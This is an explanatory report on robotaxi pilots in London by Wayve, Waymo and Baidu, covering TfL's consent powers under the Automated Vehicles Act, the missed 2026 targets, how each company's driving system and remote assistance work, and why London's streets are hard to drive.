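Baidu showed an RT6 at a demonstration in London on 22 October. Its partner Lyft will handle bookings and daily operations, and Baidu will supply the cars and technical support (EconoTimes, *Lyft and Baidu Target 2027 for Apollo Go Robotaxi Rides in London*, 24 October 2026).

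Baidu and Freenow want to offer public rides and run cars with no one in the driver's seat in 2027. Both depend on regulators, and neither has a confirmed date. If the companies obtain private hire licences for the cars, the public rides could well come before the driverless ones, as they did for Wayve.

The size of the planned fleet has also become less certain. Lyft once talked of hundreds of cars, but Danny O'Gorman, who runs Freenow in the UK, said in October that the companies had not settled on a number and that it could be tens of vehicles over the next year or two. A fleet of hundreds would have to come later.

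### Uber's separate plan with Baidu

Uber has its own project with Baidu. On the day Freenow announced the Brent tests, Uber said that Apollo Go cars were now operating on public roads in London. It is unclear whether these were the cars in the Brent tests or a second group.

In late October, EconoTimes reported that "Uber and Pony.ai are planning their own robotaxi tests in London", which could mean a joint project or two separate ones. Pony.ai is another Chinese developer. Either way, Uber had originally planned to open a commercial service with Baidu by the end of 2026 and was still planning tests about two months before that deadline, so the service is very unlikely to start on time.

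Pony.ai would be a fourth developer in London, and there may be others. Stonham mentioned reports in January that Tesla was aiming for a June 2026 launch.

### The three records compared

The table gives the latest known position of each company. Fleet sizes come from different months and may have changed.

| | Wayve | Waymo | Baidu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing began | 2023 or earlier | By 9 January 2026 with humans driving; 14 April 2026 with software driving | 28 July 2026 |
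| Cars | 12 in service at launch; up to 15 approved | About 24 in January; 100 by June | Number unknown; possibly tens over the next year or two |
| Area | All of London except the airports | Parts of 19 or 20 boroughs | Brent |
| Person at the wheel | Safety driver with a private hire licence | Safety driver | Safety driver |
| Passengers | Paying passengers through Uber since 3 September | None | None |
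| Original target | Pilot from spring 2026 | Pilot in April 2026; public service between September and December | With Uber, tests by June 2026 and a commercial service by December |
| Next stated target | A larger fleet, then driverless rides; no dates | Paid driverless rides; no new date | Public rides with Freenow in 2027 |

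## Who decides whether driverless taxis may operate in London?

The national government decides, through the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), but TfL can block a driverless taxi service by refusing consent. TfL has no veto over testing without passengers, so Waymo could put 100 cars on London's roads without TfL's permission. The Mayor and the London Assembly's Transport Committee want TfL to have more power. Their argument with the government has merged with one about who is to blame for the lack of a driverless service in 2026.

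### How TfL gives or refuses consent

Section 85 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the consent of every taxi and private hire licensing authority in whose area a taxi-like service may run. In London, the only such authority is TfL. A permit that also covered towns outside the boundary would need consent from the authorities there, but the DfT does not expect cross-border services during the pilots.

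Under the DfT's guidance for local authorities, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), the DVSA sends TfL a written request once it is content for an application to proceed. TfL then has six weeks to consent or to refuse with written reasons. It must decide on the application as it stands and cannot attach conditions, such as a smaller fleet, so any negotiation has to happen before the request arrives. A refusal ends the application. The Act gives the company no specific right of appeal, though it could complain through TfL's own procedures or, presumably, ask a court to review the decision.

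The earlier talks have no time limit, and the Act sets no criteria for the decision. The DfT suggests that authorities look at how well a service fits local transport and environmental policy, and whom the company has consulted. They may also consider practical details such as the number of cars, the hours and area of service, the pick-up points, and what the cars do between passengers. They do not need to assess whether a car can drive itself safely, because the DVSA and the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) are responsible for that.

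TfL's commissioner, Andy Lord, told the Assembly in March 2026 that "safety comes first", according to TaxiPoint's *No autonomous vehicles currently meet TfL taxi and private hire licensing standards*. But the government has kept decisions about the safety of the driving for its own agencies. TfL could more easily object on related matters, such as how a robotaxi company will work with ambulance crews or help a passenger who falls ill.

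The Mayor, Sadiq Khan, set a much broader test in December 2025, when he said that consent would depend on whether an application supported the objectives of his transport strategy, as OnLondon's *‘Robocars’ will have to obey London rules, says TfL chief Andy Lord* reported. The strategy aims to eliminate deaths and serious injuries on the roads. It also aims to cut traffic by 10% to 15% and have Londoners make 80% of their trips on foot, by bicycle or on public transport, according to the London Assembly's *Autonomous Passenger Vehicles in London* (2026).

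Taxi services of any kind do little to help meet those last two targets. A robotaxi ride that replaces a bus journey counts against the 80% target, and an empty car on its way to a pick-up adds to traffic. TfL could refuse almost any robotaxi service if it applied the Mayor's test strictly, but would refuse very few if it applied the test loosely.

TfL (2025) wants self-driving services to help make the road network safer, more efficient, more accessible, less polluting and more secure. These aims have no thresholds, so a company can't tell from them how many cars or how much driving without passengers TfL would accept.

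### What TfL can do once a service is running

Christina Calderato, TfL's director of strategy, told the Transport Committee that TfL would have "no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street" (Wright, 2026, *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout*). She also said that TfL could not put conditions on permits because it does not issue them.

Calderato's description is a little too bleak, because under the DfT's guidance a company must get TfL's consent again to add cars to its permit. TfL could therefore cap a company's fleet by agreeing to a small one and refusing every later request to enlarge it. But TfL cannot withdraw consent it has already given. If an approved fleet of 50 cars blocked junctions every evening, TfL could only ask the DVSA to act.

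| Decision during the pilots | Who makes it | TfL's part |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver and no passengers | The company, under the Code of Practice | No veto; the DfT encourages companies to work with TfL |
| Whether the car can drive itself safely | The VCA, which advises the transport secretary | None required |
| Granting a permit for a taxi-like service | The DVSA | Must consent |
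| Setting permit conditions | The DVSA | Can suggest them when consulted |
| Adding cars at the company's request | The DVSA | Must consent again |
| Restricting, suspending or withdrawing a permit against the company's wishes | The DVSA | Can comment before the final decision |

The duty to consult traffic authorities under section 87 is separate from the consent requirement and applies even to a body that must also give consent. Connick, writing for the DfT, counted TfL and the boroughs among London's traffic authorities. The DVSA may therefore approach TfL twice about one application, once for consent and once for its views on matters such as pick-up points and breakdowns. In the consultation, TfL could ask for a permit condition, such as a limit on empty driving, but could not insist on one.

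Lord has pointed out that companies could apply to use self-driving vehicles for shopping and food deliveries without TfL's approval, Jaffer reports in *Give TfL full control over driverless taxi trials, ministers urged*. Ordinary traffic enforcement continues, and the registered keeper of a driverless car can still get a penalty charge notice.

### The government's case for a national permit

The DfT's argument comes largely from the Law Commissions, whose review preceded the Act. Connick summarised it in a letter to the Transport Committee on 23 June 2026. The Commissions found the existing licences a poor fit, thought that licensing self-driving cars required consistency and expertise, and recommended a national scheme. Connick wrote that under this scheme the same safety standards apply across Great Britain, while local authorities keep "appropriate influence" over services in their areas.

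He added that the government had no plans to change these roles but would keep them under review as more services opened. In July, a DfT spokesperson defended the consent requirement to Jaffer, saying that Parliament had fully scrutinised it before it became law.

Companies also want predictable rules. The business group BusinessLDN (2026) told the committee that a "clear, proportionate and predictable route to market" would make London more competitive. Companies would not have such a route if they had to learn new permit rules in every city.

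The VCA judges whether the software can drive, and the permit is a separate approval. There is a strong safety argument for making the first judgement nationally, since it would be wasteful, and possibly dangerous, for each city to employ its own engineers to assess the same software. But the DfT's own guidance for local authorities forecasts that permits will in the long run deal mainly with matters such as safeguarding, accessibility and punctuality, and TfL has long experience of regulating passenger services. The need for consistent vehicle safety therefore does not settle who should issue permits after 2027.

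The national scheme is also less consistent than the DfT implies. Any licensing authority in England can already refuse consent for its own reasons, so companies will have to satisfy different local demands whoever signs the permit. The scheme does offer a single team that gains experience from every application, though this would help a small council more than TfL.

### The case for control by London

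The Transport Committee's report, published on 12 October 2026, recommended that the government let TfL issue and withdraw permits and limit fleet sizes when the full regulations take effect in 2027. The committee regards the present system as an interim arrangement for small trials, EconoTimes reported. Until the law changes, the London Assembly Transport Committee wants TfL to weigh each application very carefully, because consent is TfL's only chance to influence the original permit.

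Much of the case for local control is about accountability. Caroline Russell, the committee's chair, told Jaffer that the government appeared to have "stepped in on London's devolved powers". TfL manages London's transport network and answers to an elected Mayor, but a national agency would decide whether to suspend a service that was delaying the city's buses. The transport writer Wolmar (2026) agreed in *London is the big test for driverless cars* that introducing the cars needed more local democratic control.

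Lord made a similar complaint in March. He warned that the DfT could have more power over self-driving vehicles than TfL has, and said that this must not interfere with London's devolved powers. He also wanted TfL to be able to enforce rules on commercial services and recover its costs. Costs are a problem during the pilots because TfL must examine companies' proposals without charging an application fee.

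Wright argued that Londoners seemed to support the committee's approach. He cited a YouGov survey for the committee in which 42% of Londoners opposed robotaxis and 29% supported them. This result is some reason for TfL to be cautious, but people who oppose robotaxis do not necessarily want TfL to be the body that licenses them.

A cap on robotaxi fleets would give TfL a power it lacks over ordinary minicabs. TfL has said that it cannot cap private hire numbers and has asked the government for that power, TaxiPoint reported in August. OnLondon put the number of registered minicabs at about 130,000, and Lord said in March that the total was heading towards "unsustainable" levels. If the government allowed a cap on robotaxis alone, Waymo could reasonably ask why one more of its cars would cause more congestion than one more minicab. TfL's experience with minicabs is still a good argument for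 settling the question early, because a limit would be much easier to introduce when there are a few hundred robotaxis than when there are tens of thousands.

On 1 November, EconoTimes relayed a Guardian report that Khan was lobbying for TfL to have more powers over automated vehicles and had raised the possibility of a cap. He cited congestion, air quality and drivers' livelihoods. The Guardian did not report a proposed number or date.

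### Why did driverless taxis miss their dates?

The government's timetable explains why there was no driverless service in the spring. Companies could not legally apply for a permit until 15 May. If one had applied that day and the DVSA had immediately asked TfL for consent, TfL would have had until 25 June to reply, after spring had ended. The car would also still have needed its national approvals.

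In July, the trade body techUK wrote that services awaited TfL's approval of "pilot applications now under consideration". It may have meant informal proposals, because TfL was in talks with several potential operators at the time, according to Jaffer's unnamed TfL sources. On 15 October, Wright reported that none of the three projects had submitted a formal permit application to the DVSA. TfL had still received no formal request by 21 October.

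Kersley reported that anonymous sources had told the Financial Times the companies had not applied because TfL had refused to produce the guidelines they needed. The guidance was certainly missing. In July, Jaffer's sources had expected it "shortly", and in October the Transport Committee recorded that TfL had promised to publish some but had given no timeframe. But the claim that its absence held the companies back comes from the Financial Times's anonymous sources, who may have had an interest in blaming TfL.

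The claim is partly plausible. No law requires TfL to publish guidance before it decides, and a company could have applied without any. But a refusal would have ended the application, perhaps with bad publicity, so a cautious company had good reason to find out what TfL wanted before applying.

The missing guidance cannot explain why the cars lacked national approval, because the VCA assesses them without TfL's help. The government had not yet listed any of them as self-driving. No public document shows whether the companies were not ready to apply, the assessment was taking a long time, or the companies saw little point in finishing it while TfL's position was unclear.

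Evidence about the companies' readiness is mixed. Wright's *How will ‘robotaxis’ work in London?* describes Wayve's system as "ready to go" in July, but no company had completed even the first stage of an application by early September. Kersley, who interviewed TfL insiders, companies and researchers, attributed the delay partly to the limits of the technology. A company can be ready to offer supervised rides, as Wayve was, well before it can prove that its car is safe with nobody at the wheel.

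Lord's best-known comment on the issue came in March, when he told the Assembly during a discussion of private hire rules that "no driverless vehicle can do that as it stands". Stonham (2026), in *Khan and Alexander face standoff over Robotaxi approval in London*, treated the warning as part of a growing conflict between TfL and the government. Lord was right about private hire law, but a driverless service with a permit is exempt from it.

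TaxiPoint's *NEW SET OF RULES* reported that TfL officials told the committee in 2025 that a driverless Uber service was unlikely to fall under taxi or private hire licensing. But when Russell asked in March whether TfL could block such a service, Lord replied that it could refuse a licence to vehicles that did not meet its standards. TfL can refuse consent, not a licence. The two answers might have left companies unsure what they would have to prove to TfL. The government had not yet published the final permit regulations, which may explain some of the confusion.

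Kersley also blames "internal fighting at TfL" and a Green Party power struggle at City Hall. His interviewees included current and former TfL insiders, but no public document supports these explanations. A dispute inside TfL could well have slowed the guidance, but it would not have stopped a company from getting its car approved.

On the public evidence, TfL probably contributed to the delay without being the main cause. It was slow to explain its requirements and gave mixed messages about the law. But the government opened applications too late to meet its own spring target, and five months later the companies had no formally listed car and no consent request pending with TfL.

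### What has happened since the committee reported?

On 15 July, the App Drivers & Couriers Union called on Andy Burnham, who was about to succeed Keir Starmer as prime minister, to pause the deployment of robotaxis (Morning Star, *Taxi drivers' union calls on Burnham to halt driverless car trials*). Wright, citing the Financial Times, wrote in October that Burnham's team seemed to have been uneasy about the pace of the rollout. There is no sign that the government has closed or paused the permit scheme, and the Transport Secretary was still meeting Waymo in November.

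Wright thinks the committee's case for devolution should appeal to Burnham, a former mayor of Greater Manchester. In June, before Burnham took office, the DfT gave its clearest statement that it had no plans to change TfL's role. Ministers do not appear to have responded publicly to the October recommendations, but they still have time to accept some of them before the full regulations take effect.

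TfL has not publicly accepted or rejected the proposal that it should issue permits. Wright expected the committee's findings to inform the guidance that TfL was drafting in October, which might cover fleet numbers and areas of operation. The committee wanted the guidance to include strict safety standards, data-sharing and compulsory monitoring of the miles that cars drive empty. It is unclear how TfL would enforce such requirements after giving consent, unless the DVSA also wrote them into the permit.

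Before the report came out, Waymo said in a September document called "Vision for London" that it was "ready to work with London to earn its consent", Wright reported. Waymo had good reason to say this, since the city can end its application, but the statement does not commit it to supporting a cap or a TfL-run permit system. Neither Wayve nor Baidu seems to have responded publicly to those two proposals.

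The London Assembly has continued to press for a different approach, and on 3 December it called on the Mayor and TfL to research a model for the technology led by public transport (*Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology*, 2026). In early December there was still no sign that TfL had published its consent guidance.

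## How do the three companies' cars drive themselves?

Wayve, Waymo and Baidu all use software that has learned to drive from data. Wayve uses one learned model to turn sensor readings into driving decisions, without detailed maps. Waymo combines large learned models with detailed maps, more sensors than Wayve and a separate safety check. Baidu's system also has a large learned model and many sensors, but the company describes it in much less detail.

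### The driving task, step by step

A robotaxi coming up behind a cyclist on a two-way street must first detect what is around it. A camera records colour and detail, so software can read signs and tell a red light from a green one. Lidar bounces laser beams off objects to build a three-dimensional picture made of points, even in the dark. Radar uses radio waves to measure the distance and speed of objects. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the three as complementary. For example, lidar measures shapes very precisely, while radar still works in heavy rain, fog or dust that blocks a camera's view.

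The software also has to locate the car. Satellite positioning can be several metres out between tall buildings, which is too inaccurate to distinguish one lane from the next. Some companies therefore make a high-definition (HD) map in advance, which records features such as lanes, kerbs and traffic lights in detail. Waymo's software matches its map with live sensor data to find the car's exact position, according to Automotive Dive. Without such a map, the software has to identify the lanes from live sensor data.

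Next, the software predicts what everyone nearby may do. The cyclist might carry straight on or swing out to pass a parked van. The software then chooses a path and a speed. For example, it may stay behind the cyclist until there is room to overtake. Finally, it steers, brakes and accelerates to follow that plan. The cycle repeats many times a second.

When a part fails or the software cannot handle a situation, the safety driver in a supervised car can take over. A driverless car has to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, often by pulling over and stopping. It needs backup equipment, such as a second computer and a second way to brake, so that it can still do this after a fault.

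Older self-driving systems split these jobs between separate programs. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls this a modular pipeline and contrasts it with end-to-end driving, in which a learned system turns sensor readings directly into control commands. End-to-end systems learn mainly by imitating large amounts of human driving. Some also use reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and receives rewards or penalties.

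### The sensors on the London cars

Wayve says only that its passenger cars in London have "surround sensors". Driving Vision News (2026) examined one of Wayve's test Mach-Es and found a ring of cameras, radar mainly at the front, and no lidar on the roof. But Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* lists lidar among the sensors used by an autonomous vehicle like Wayve's. Shirouzu reported for Reuters that Wayve designs its software to work with many kinds of sensor, so the two accounts may describe different cars. The cars now carrying passengers may differ from both.

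In London, Waymo uses Jaguars that it originally equipped for its American service with its fifth-generation system. The system that Waymo (2026) described in detail in February, with 17-megapixel cameras, is the sixth generation, for newer vehicles such as the Ojai. Electrek reports that the Jaguar has 29 cameras and five lidars. It also reports that the newer system has 23 sensors, 42% fewer than the older one, which implies that the Jaguar has about 40 sensors, including about six radars.

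The RT6 had 38 sensors when Baidu announced it in 2022, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Baidu reveals low-cost Level 4 AV for 2023 deployment on Apollo Go*. *Reimagining Mobility*, a later slide deck by Baidu executive Helen Pan, gives "over 40", so the cars in Brent may carry a few more than the table shows.

| | Wayve test Mach-E | Waymo Jaguar I-Pace | Baidu RT6 as announced |
|---|---|---|---|
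| Cameras | A ring covering all directions | 29 | 12 |
| Lidar | None on the roof | 5 | 8 |
| Radar | Mainly at the front | 6 (calculated) | 6 |
| Other sensors | None reported | Microphones | 12 ultrasonic sensors |

Ultrasonic sensors measure short distances with sound, as parking sensors do. Waymo's microphones pick up sirens and can often detect which direction an emergency vehicle is coming from before it is in view. Waymo says it has "long" used microphones, so the London Jaguars presumably have them too.

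Wayve saves money by using fewer sensors. Autocar's *A ride in UK's first autonomous taxi* reports that estimates for converting a Jaguar start at around $30,000, while Wayve puts its own sensor hardware at $1,000 to $2,000. The comparison is rough because the Jaguar figure is an outside estimate and the Wayve figure is the company's claim about its test cars. A Wayve car with nobody at the wheel may well need more equipment.

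Waymo argues that cutting sensors reduces safety too much. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reported that Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice-president of onboard software, said the company's training showed far better visibility with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any of them missing. Axios read this as an attack on Tesla, which uses cameras alone. The criticism applies less directly to Wayve, whose test car had radar as well as cameras.

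### Wayve: from sensors to driving in one model

Wayve trains a single model to turn sensor data into driving decisions. Training adjusts the model's internal settings until its choices resemble good driving. Engineers do not write a separate rule for every kind of junction.

Ingenia describes Wayve's first demonstration, in which a system learned to drive in a day from camera footage and occasional corrections by a safety driver. With less than 40 hours of driving data from around Cambridge, the model could soon drive around the block and respond correctly to traffic lights. Crossing London with a passenger is far harder. With a full set of sensors, the model has to process tens of millions of new numbers ten times a second.

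Wayve now trains its model on data from more than 70 countries and many types of vehicle, according to a funding announcement published by Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, one of its investors. The company hopes this variety will teach the model general driving skills that work on unfamiliar streets.

Wayve's *Autonomy for any vehicle, anywhere* describes the software as "mapless", meaning it does not need HD maps. The car still needs a route to the passenger's destination, so it presumably uses an ordinary navigation map.

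Wayve has built a family of models called GAIA to simulate rare and dangerous events, which are hard to record on real roads. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Generative Physical Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GAIA-1 breaks video, text and driving actions into small units called tokens and predicts which tokens come next, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Another component turns the predictions into video. Engineers can describe a scene, choose an action for the car and generate what might happen next. *GAIA-2* (2025) extends this to several camera views at once and a wider range of places. A convincing video can still get the physics or another driver's reaction wrong, so success in simulation is weaker evidence than success on the road.

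### Waymo: learned models, maps and a separate check

Waymo's cars, like Wayve's, now rely on learned models to drive. Waymo began with many specialised models, such as one that detected pedestrians and another that noticed when a light changed, and has since replaced them with fewer, larger ones. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, talks of a shift from "AV 1.0" to "AV 2.0", which can wrongly suggest that Waymo's cars still follow hand-written rules while Wayve's have learned to drive.

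Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the current design, the Waymo Foundation Model. It has these main parts:

- A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and identifies objects quickly enough for immediate driving decisions.
- A vision-language model (VLM), which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the lane beside it may be clear, but the VLM can signal that the car should turn around or take another route.
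- A world decoder uses the output of the other two to predict what road users will do and to propose a path for the car.

The VLM is too slow to control a moving car by itself, so the encoder handles anything urgent.

Waymo trains these parts together, so when the final path is wrong, training can correct the earlier stages as well as the last one. This is a central feature of end-to-end learning. But the parts also produce information that engineers can inspect, such as a list of nearby objects and the layout of the road. On the car, a separate validation layer checks every path against physical limits and traffic law, and should block any that risks a collision. Waymo says this layer also uses AI.

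The full models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo uses them as "teachers" to train smaller "student" models that can. Other versions of the same model power a simulator and a "critic", which searches recordings for poor driving. When the critic finds a bad manoeuvre, Waymo generates better alternatives, retrains the driving model on them and tests the result in simulation. Unlike in a replayed recording, traffic in the simulator reacts to the robotaxi. If the robotaxi brakes suddenly, for example, the car behind brakes too.

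CleanTechnica's *Waymo Showers Us With More Information On Driving Simulation* (2026) reported that Waymo introduced its own generative simulator, the Waymo World Model, in February 2026. Waymo and Wayve therefore create practice material in similar ways. Their systems differ mainly in their sensors, their maps and how much engineers can check of what the software does between receiving sensor data and steering the car.

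Waymo's software uses an HD map, a stored record of the road, as one input among several. The map helps in poor visibility and lets the onboard computer focus its processing on whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. If the street has changed, the software should be able to rely on the live sensors instead.

### Baidu: the RT6 and its driving model

Baidu unveiled its Autonomous Driving Foundation Model (ADFM) in May 2024 and built it into its RT6 robotaxis (Zhang, 2024, *Baidu's Apollo Launches World's First Foundation Model Supporting L4 Autonomous Driving*). Baidu Apollo's *Apollo Automotive Robot* says the system combines cameras with lidar and learns from human driving to produce more natural and safer paths. It also uses a vision-language model to interpret city streets and avoid detours and congestion. The RT6 seems closer in hardware and software to Waymo's Jaguar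 than to Wayve's Ford.

The role of maps is less clear. Baidu's RT6 probably uses a detailed map, because Baidu lists "high-precision localization" among the functions that have a backup, and this kind of localisation usually depends on one.

Baidu says more about what happens when equipment fails. The RT6 has two computing units and backups in ten areas, including steering, braking, power and the 5G connection. It also has six levels of minimal-risk response for when something goes wrong, presumably ranging from a small change in driving to an immediate stop.

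Baidu also offers outside developers a version of its software, Apollo Open Platform 10.0, which it designed around ADFM, according to Gasgoo's *Baidu launches Apollo Open Platform 10.0 to advance autonomous driving development* (2024). The Brent cars may run different software, so the public platform is an uncertain guide to how they drive.

### What changes when a system moves to a new city?

A company that depends on HD maps must survey the streets before it can offer rides and then keep the map up to date. In London, Waymo began testing with software in control at least three months after it first drove there manually, although mapping was only part of the preparation. Waymo says the map gives it a head start on proving the system safe and allows it to run a driverless service from the first passenger trip.

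Wayve avoids the expense of HD mapping and the risk that a map is wrong. However, its software must work out the road layout afresh on every journey, including where parked cars hide markings that a map-based system would have on record.

Wayve's and Baidu's claims about how quickly they can expand to new cities are hard to compare. Wayve can adapt to new cities and vehicles "in weeks", according to Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, while Baidu said in 2024 that ADFM would let it deploy driverless taxis in a new city within six months. Launching a driverless service, as Baidu describes, is much harder than adapting the software.

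Wayve has also published a test of how well its model adapts. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reported that performance improved eightfold after only 100 hours of data from a new type of vehicle, with similar results for new places. This is good evidence that the model carries over much of what it has learned. But if performance was poor to begin with, the car might still need a safety driver after an eightfold improvement.

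Left-hand traffic should be easiest for Wayve, which trained its software in Cambridge and London. Waymo's driverless miles come from America and most of Baidu's from mainland China, and traffic keeps to the right in both places. An HD map can record the direction of every lane, which should help a car stay on the correct side. The software that predicts other people's behaviour also has to adjust, because British drivers go clockwise around roundabouts and pedestrians crossing the road first meet traffic from their right. Waymo can train its software for both in its simulated London.

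Waymo's Jaguars still have their steering wheels on the left. This doesn't affect the software, but the safety driver sits next to the kerb and can't see as well past a parked lorry.

### Can engineers find out why a car made a mistake?

If a Waymo car hits a traffic cone, engineers can check whether the software detected the cone, what path it proposed and why the validation layer allowed it. With a pure end-to-end system, they may be able to interpret only the sensor data and the resulting action, not the millions of internal numbers in between. Waymo calls this kind of system a "black box" and says it tried the approach but could not meet its safety standard at scale.

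Axios points out that this argument suits Waymo, because the standards Waymo wants everyone to meet favour a company with 15 years of testing. Axios also considers the dispute unsettled, since rapid progress in AI could still reveal a faster way. Waymo accepts part of Wayve's case. It found that a large collection of specialised models became impossible to maintain, and one reason for end-to-end training is to avoid rules and divisions that people have chosen badly.

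Wayve has also tried to make its models easier to understand. Its LINGO project uses ordinary language to train and explain driving models. An explanation might be that the car slowed down for a pedestrian. These explanations are useful clues, but even a plausible one doesn't prove what caused the action.

Either company can test its software without understanding every internal number, by running it through thousands of versions of the same junction and counting the failures. But retraining a model to fix one fault can change how it drives elsewhere, so the company has to repeat many old tests after an update. This applies to Waymo's large models as well as Wayve's. Waymo's validation layer may catch a new mistake before the car acts on it, provided the layer can recognise the mistake.

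### What can a remote worker do?

Waymo's remote staff respond when a car's software sends a request, perhaps because the road ahead is confusing. They do not watch each car continuously. They can view the car's camera footage, a three-dimensional picture of its surroundings and a recording of the last few moments, according to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024). They might answer a question or suggest a path around an obstacle.

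Waymo's remote assistance staff cannot take over a car's steering, accelerator or brakes. Ryan McNamara, the company's head of operations, described the limits of their role in a February 2026 letter, which Senator Edward J. Markey's office published as part of an American inquiry into remote assistance. The car keeps driving itself while it waits for an answer to a request for help, and its software may reject the advice. Most requests are resolved before anyone replies.

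Waymo has one tool closer to remote driving, which lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 miles per hour, with its wheels at a fixed angle, to get it out of a lane on a fast road. At the time of the letter, nobody had used the tool outside training.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars. Such a small team could not be driving the whole fleet. But the ratio does not show how often the cars need help, and *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies in the inquiry refused to disclose this.

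Some people dispute whether the work of Waymo's remote staff counts as driving. Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a car can be "in charge" while a human still performs part of the driving task. This argument has some merit, since choosing a path is one of the main steps in driving and Waymo's staff sometimes propose one.

Delay is a smaller problem for advice than for remote steering. A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel between a Waymo car and the company's American centres, and 250 milliseconds between a car and its centres in the Philippines. Wrong advice is more worrying than delay. American crash investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information, which its software could have rejected.

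If the connection fails, a Waymo car should keep driving until it finds somewhere suitable to pull over. Another centre can take over if the fault is at Waymo's end. Markey's office notes that the plan to pull over relies on the car being able to stop safely without human guidance. On a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, it might have to keep going for some distance or block the road.

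Baidu's remote operators can drive its cars, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes. If so, Baidu would have to operate differently in a driverless London pilot, because the British pilot guidance limits remote staff to giving advice. Losing the connection would also matter more while a remote operator was steering, which may be one reason the RT6 has a backup for its 5G link.

Wayve currently needs less remote help because the safety driver can deal with a confusing road. It is unclear how Wayve and Uber would divide the remote work in a driverless service.

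### How each car might handle a closed lane

Roadworks might close the left-hand lane of a two-way street. Cones direct traffic into the oncoming lane, and temporary lights let each side through in turn. The car has to obey a signal that was not there last week and then drive on what is normally the wrong side of the road.

Wayve's model would use the cones, the lights and the waiting traffic together to plan a path. It has no HD map that could conflict with what the cameras show. Wayve's cars have almost certainly encountered roadworks like these in their years of driving in London, so the model would probably stop at the red light and follow the cones on green. Wayve could also use GAIA to generate scenes of the same street at night or in the rain. If the model mistook a permanent light further along for the temporary one, the safety driver would have to brake, and it is unclear what would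 catch the error in a driverless car.

In a Waymo car, the lidar would pick out the shape of the cones and the cameras the colour of the light. The map would show an open lane where the sensors detected an obstruction, which should help the software detect that something had changed. The VLM might also identify the scene as roadworks. The world decoder would then have to propose a path through the oncoming lane, and the validation layer would have to accept it, although it should reject the same path on an ordinary day. These steps are an inference from Waymo's published design. The car might then request advice through remote assistance, a step that is better documented. Waymo's own example is a car that meets an unusual arrangement of cones at a construction site.

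Waymo has had trouble with related situations in America. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that Waymo's cars kept meeting unexpected situations as the company expanded. According to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, the company recalled its robotaxis on 20 November 2026 to update how they handle closed motorway lanes and junctions where a person is directing traffic. California had already banned them from its motorways that month after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to pass a police car that was deliberately holding back traffic. A slow London street with working lights is easier to handle, but if the lights failed and a worker directed traffic by hand, the car would face the kind of problem that led to the recall.

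Baidu's RT6 would probably detect the roadworks much as the Jaguar would, with lidar, cameras and a VLM. If it uses a detailed map, it would also have to recognise that the map was out of date. Pan lists changing route and driving on narrow roads among the system's abilities, so the software might avoid the street. If the car got stuck in China, a remote operator could perhaps drive it past the cones, but in Brent the safety driver would do it.

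## Why are London's streets a hard test?

London is a hard test mainly because drivers there so often have to negotiate with other people. Side streets lined with parked cars lack the lanes and traffic lights that show who goes first on a wide avenue, so two drivers have to work it out themselves, perhaps while a cyclist squeezes past and somebody steps off the kerb. Wayve's cars have coped well on short rides with journalists and politicians, but people outside the cars have described robotaxis getting stuck.

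### Old streets and blocked views

*Self-driving taxis hit London, a city with such complex streets* (Chan, 2026) contrasts London's convoluted road network, which dates back to Roman times, with the grids of San Francisco and Phoenix. Black cab drivers have to memorise 25,000 streets to pass the Knowledge, according to CBS News' *Robotaxis coming to London pose a threat to traditional cabbies*. But planning a route across London is the easy part for a robotaxi, which can do it as readily as a phone can.

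The irregular layout causes more trouble at junctions. Streets meet at odd angles, and buildings or parked vans hide what is coming. Waymo says its sensors reach up to 300 metres, but that doesn't help much when a terrace of houses blocks the view at 20 metres. The car has to edge forward until its sensors have a clear view, without moving into somebody's path.

Right turns are the hardest case because in Britain they cross oncoming traffic. During Autocar's 40-minute ride in north London, a Wayve car crept out to turn right with its view blocked and no green arrow to hold back oncoming traffic. Waymo says the placement of its sensors helps its cars see around other vehicles. That should give them an advantage on these turns over human drivers, who sit a couple of metres behind the front bumper.

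A Waymo car and a motorbike collided on the Old Kent Road on 27 June, according to O'Malley (2026) in the newsletter *Odds and Ends of History*. The car was leaving a queue of traffic to turn right into a side street, and the motorbike was coming the other way. It is unclear whether the software or the safety driver was controlling the car.

The driving test failure rate, a popular measure of London's difficulty, is weaker evidence than it seems. Just over half of driving tests in London end in failure, according to the Irish Times, but about half of candidates fail across Britain.

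### Pedestrians and zebra crossings

Pedestrians in Britain can legally cross the road away from marked crossings. Steven McNamara, who leads the Licensed Taxi Drivers' Association, told Chan it was "virtually impossible" to drive anywhere in London without somebody walking in front of you. The software therefore has to allow for a person stepping out from almost any stretch of kerb. The car will hardly move if it brakes for everyone who stands near the road, but it may brake too late if it waits until they step out.

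A zebra crossing has stripes but no traffic lights. The Highway Code, the official rule book for British road users, says drivers must give way to people already on the crossing and should give way to people waiting to use it. Software can easily detect a person beside the crossing, but it is harder to tell whether that person is about to cross, checking a phone or waiting for a friend.

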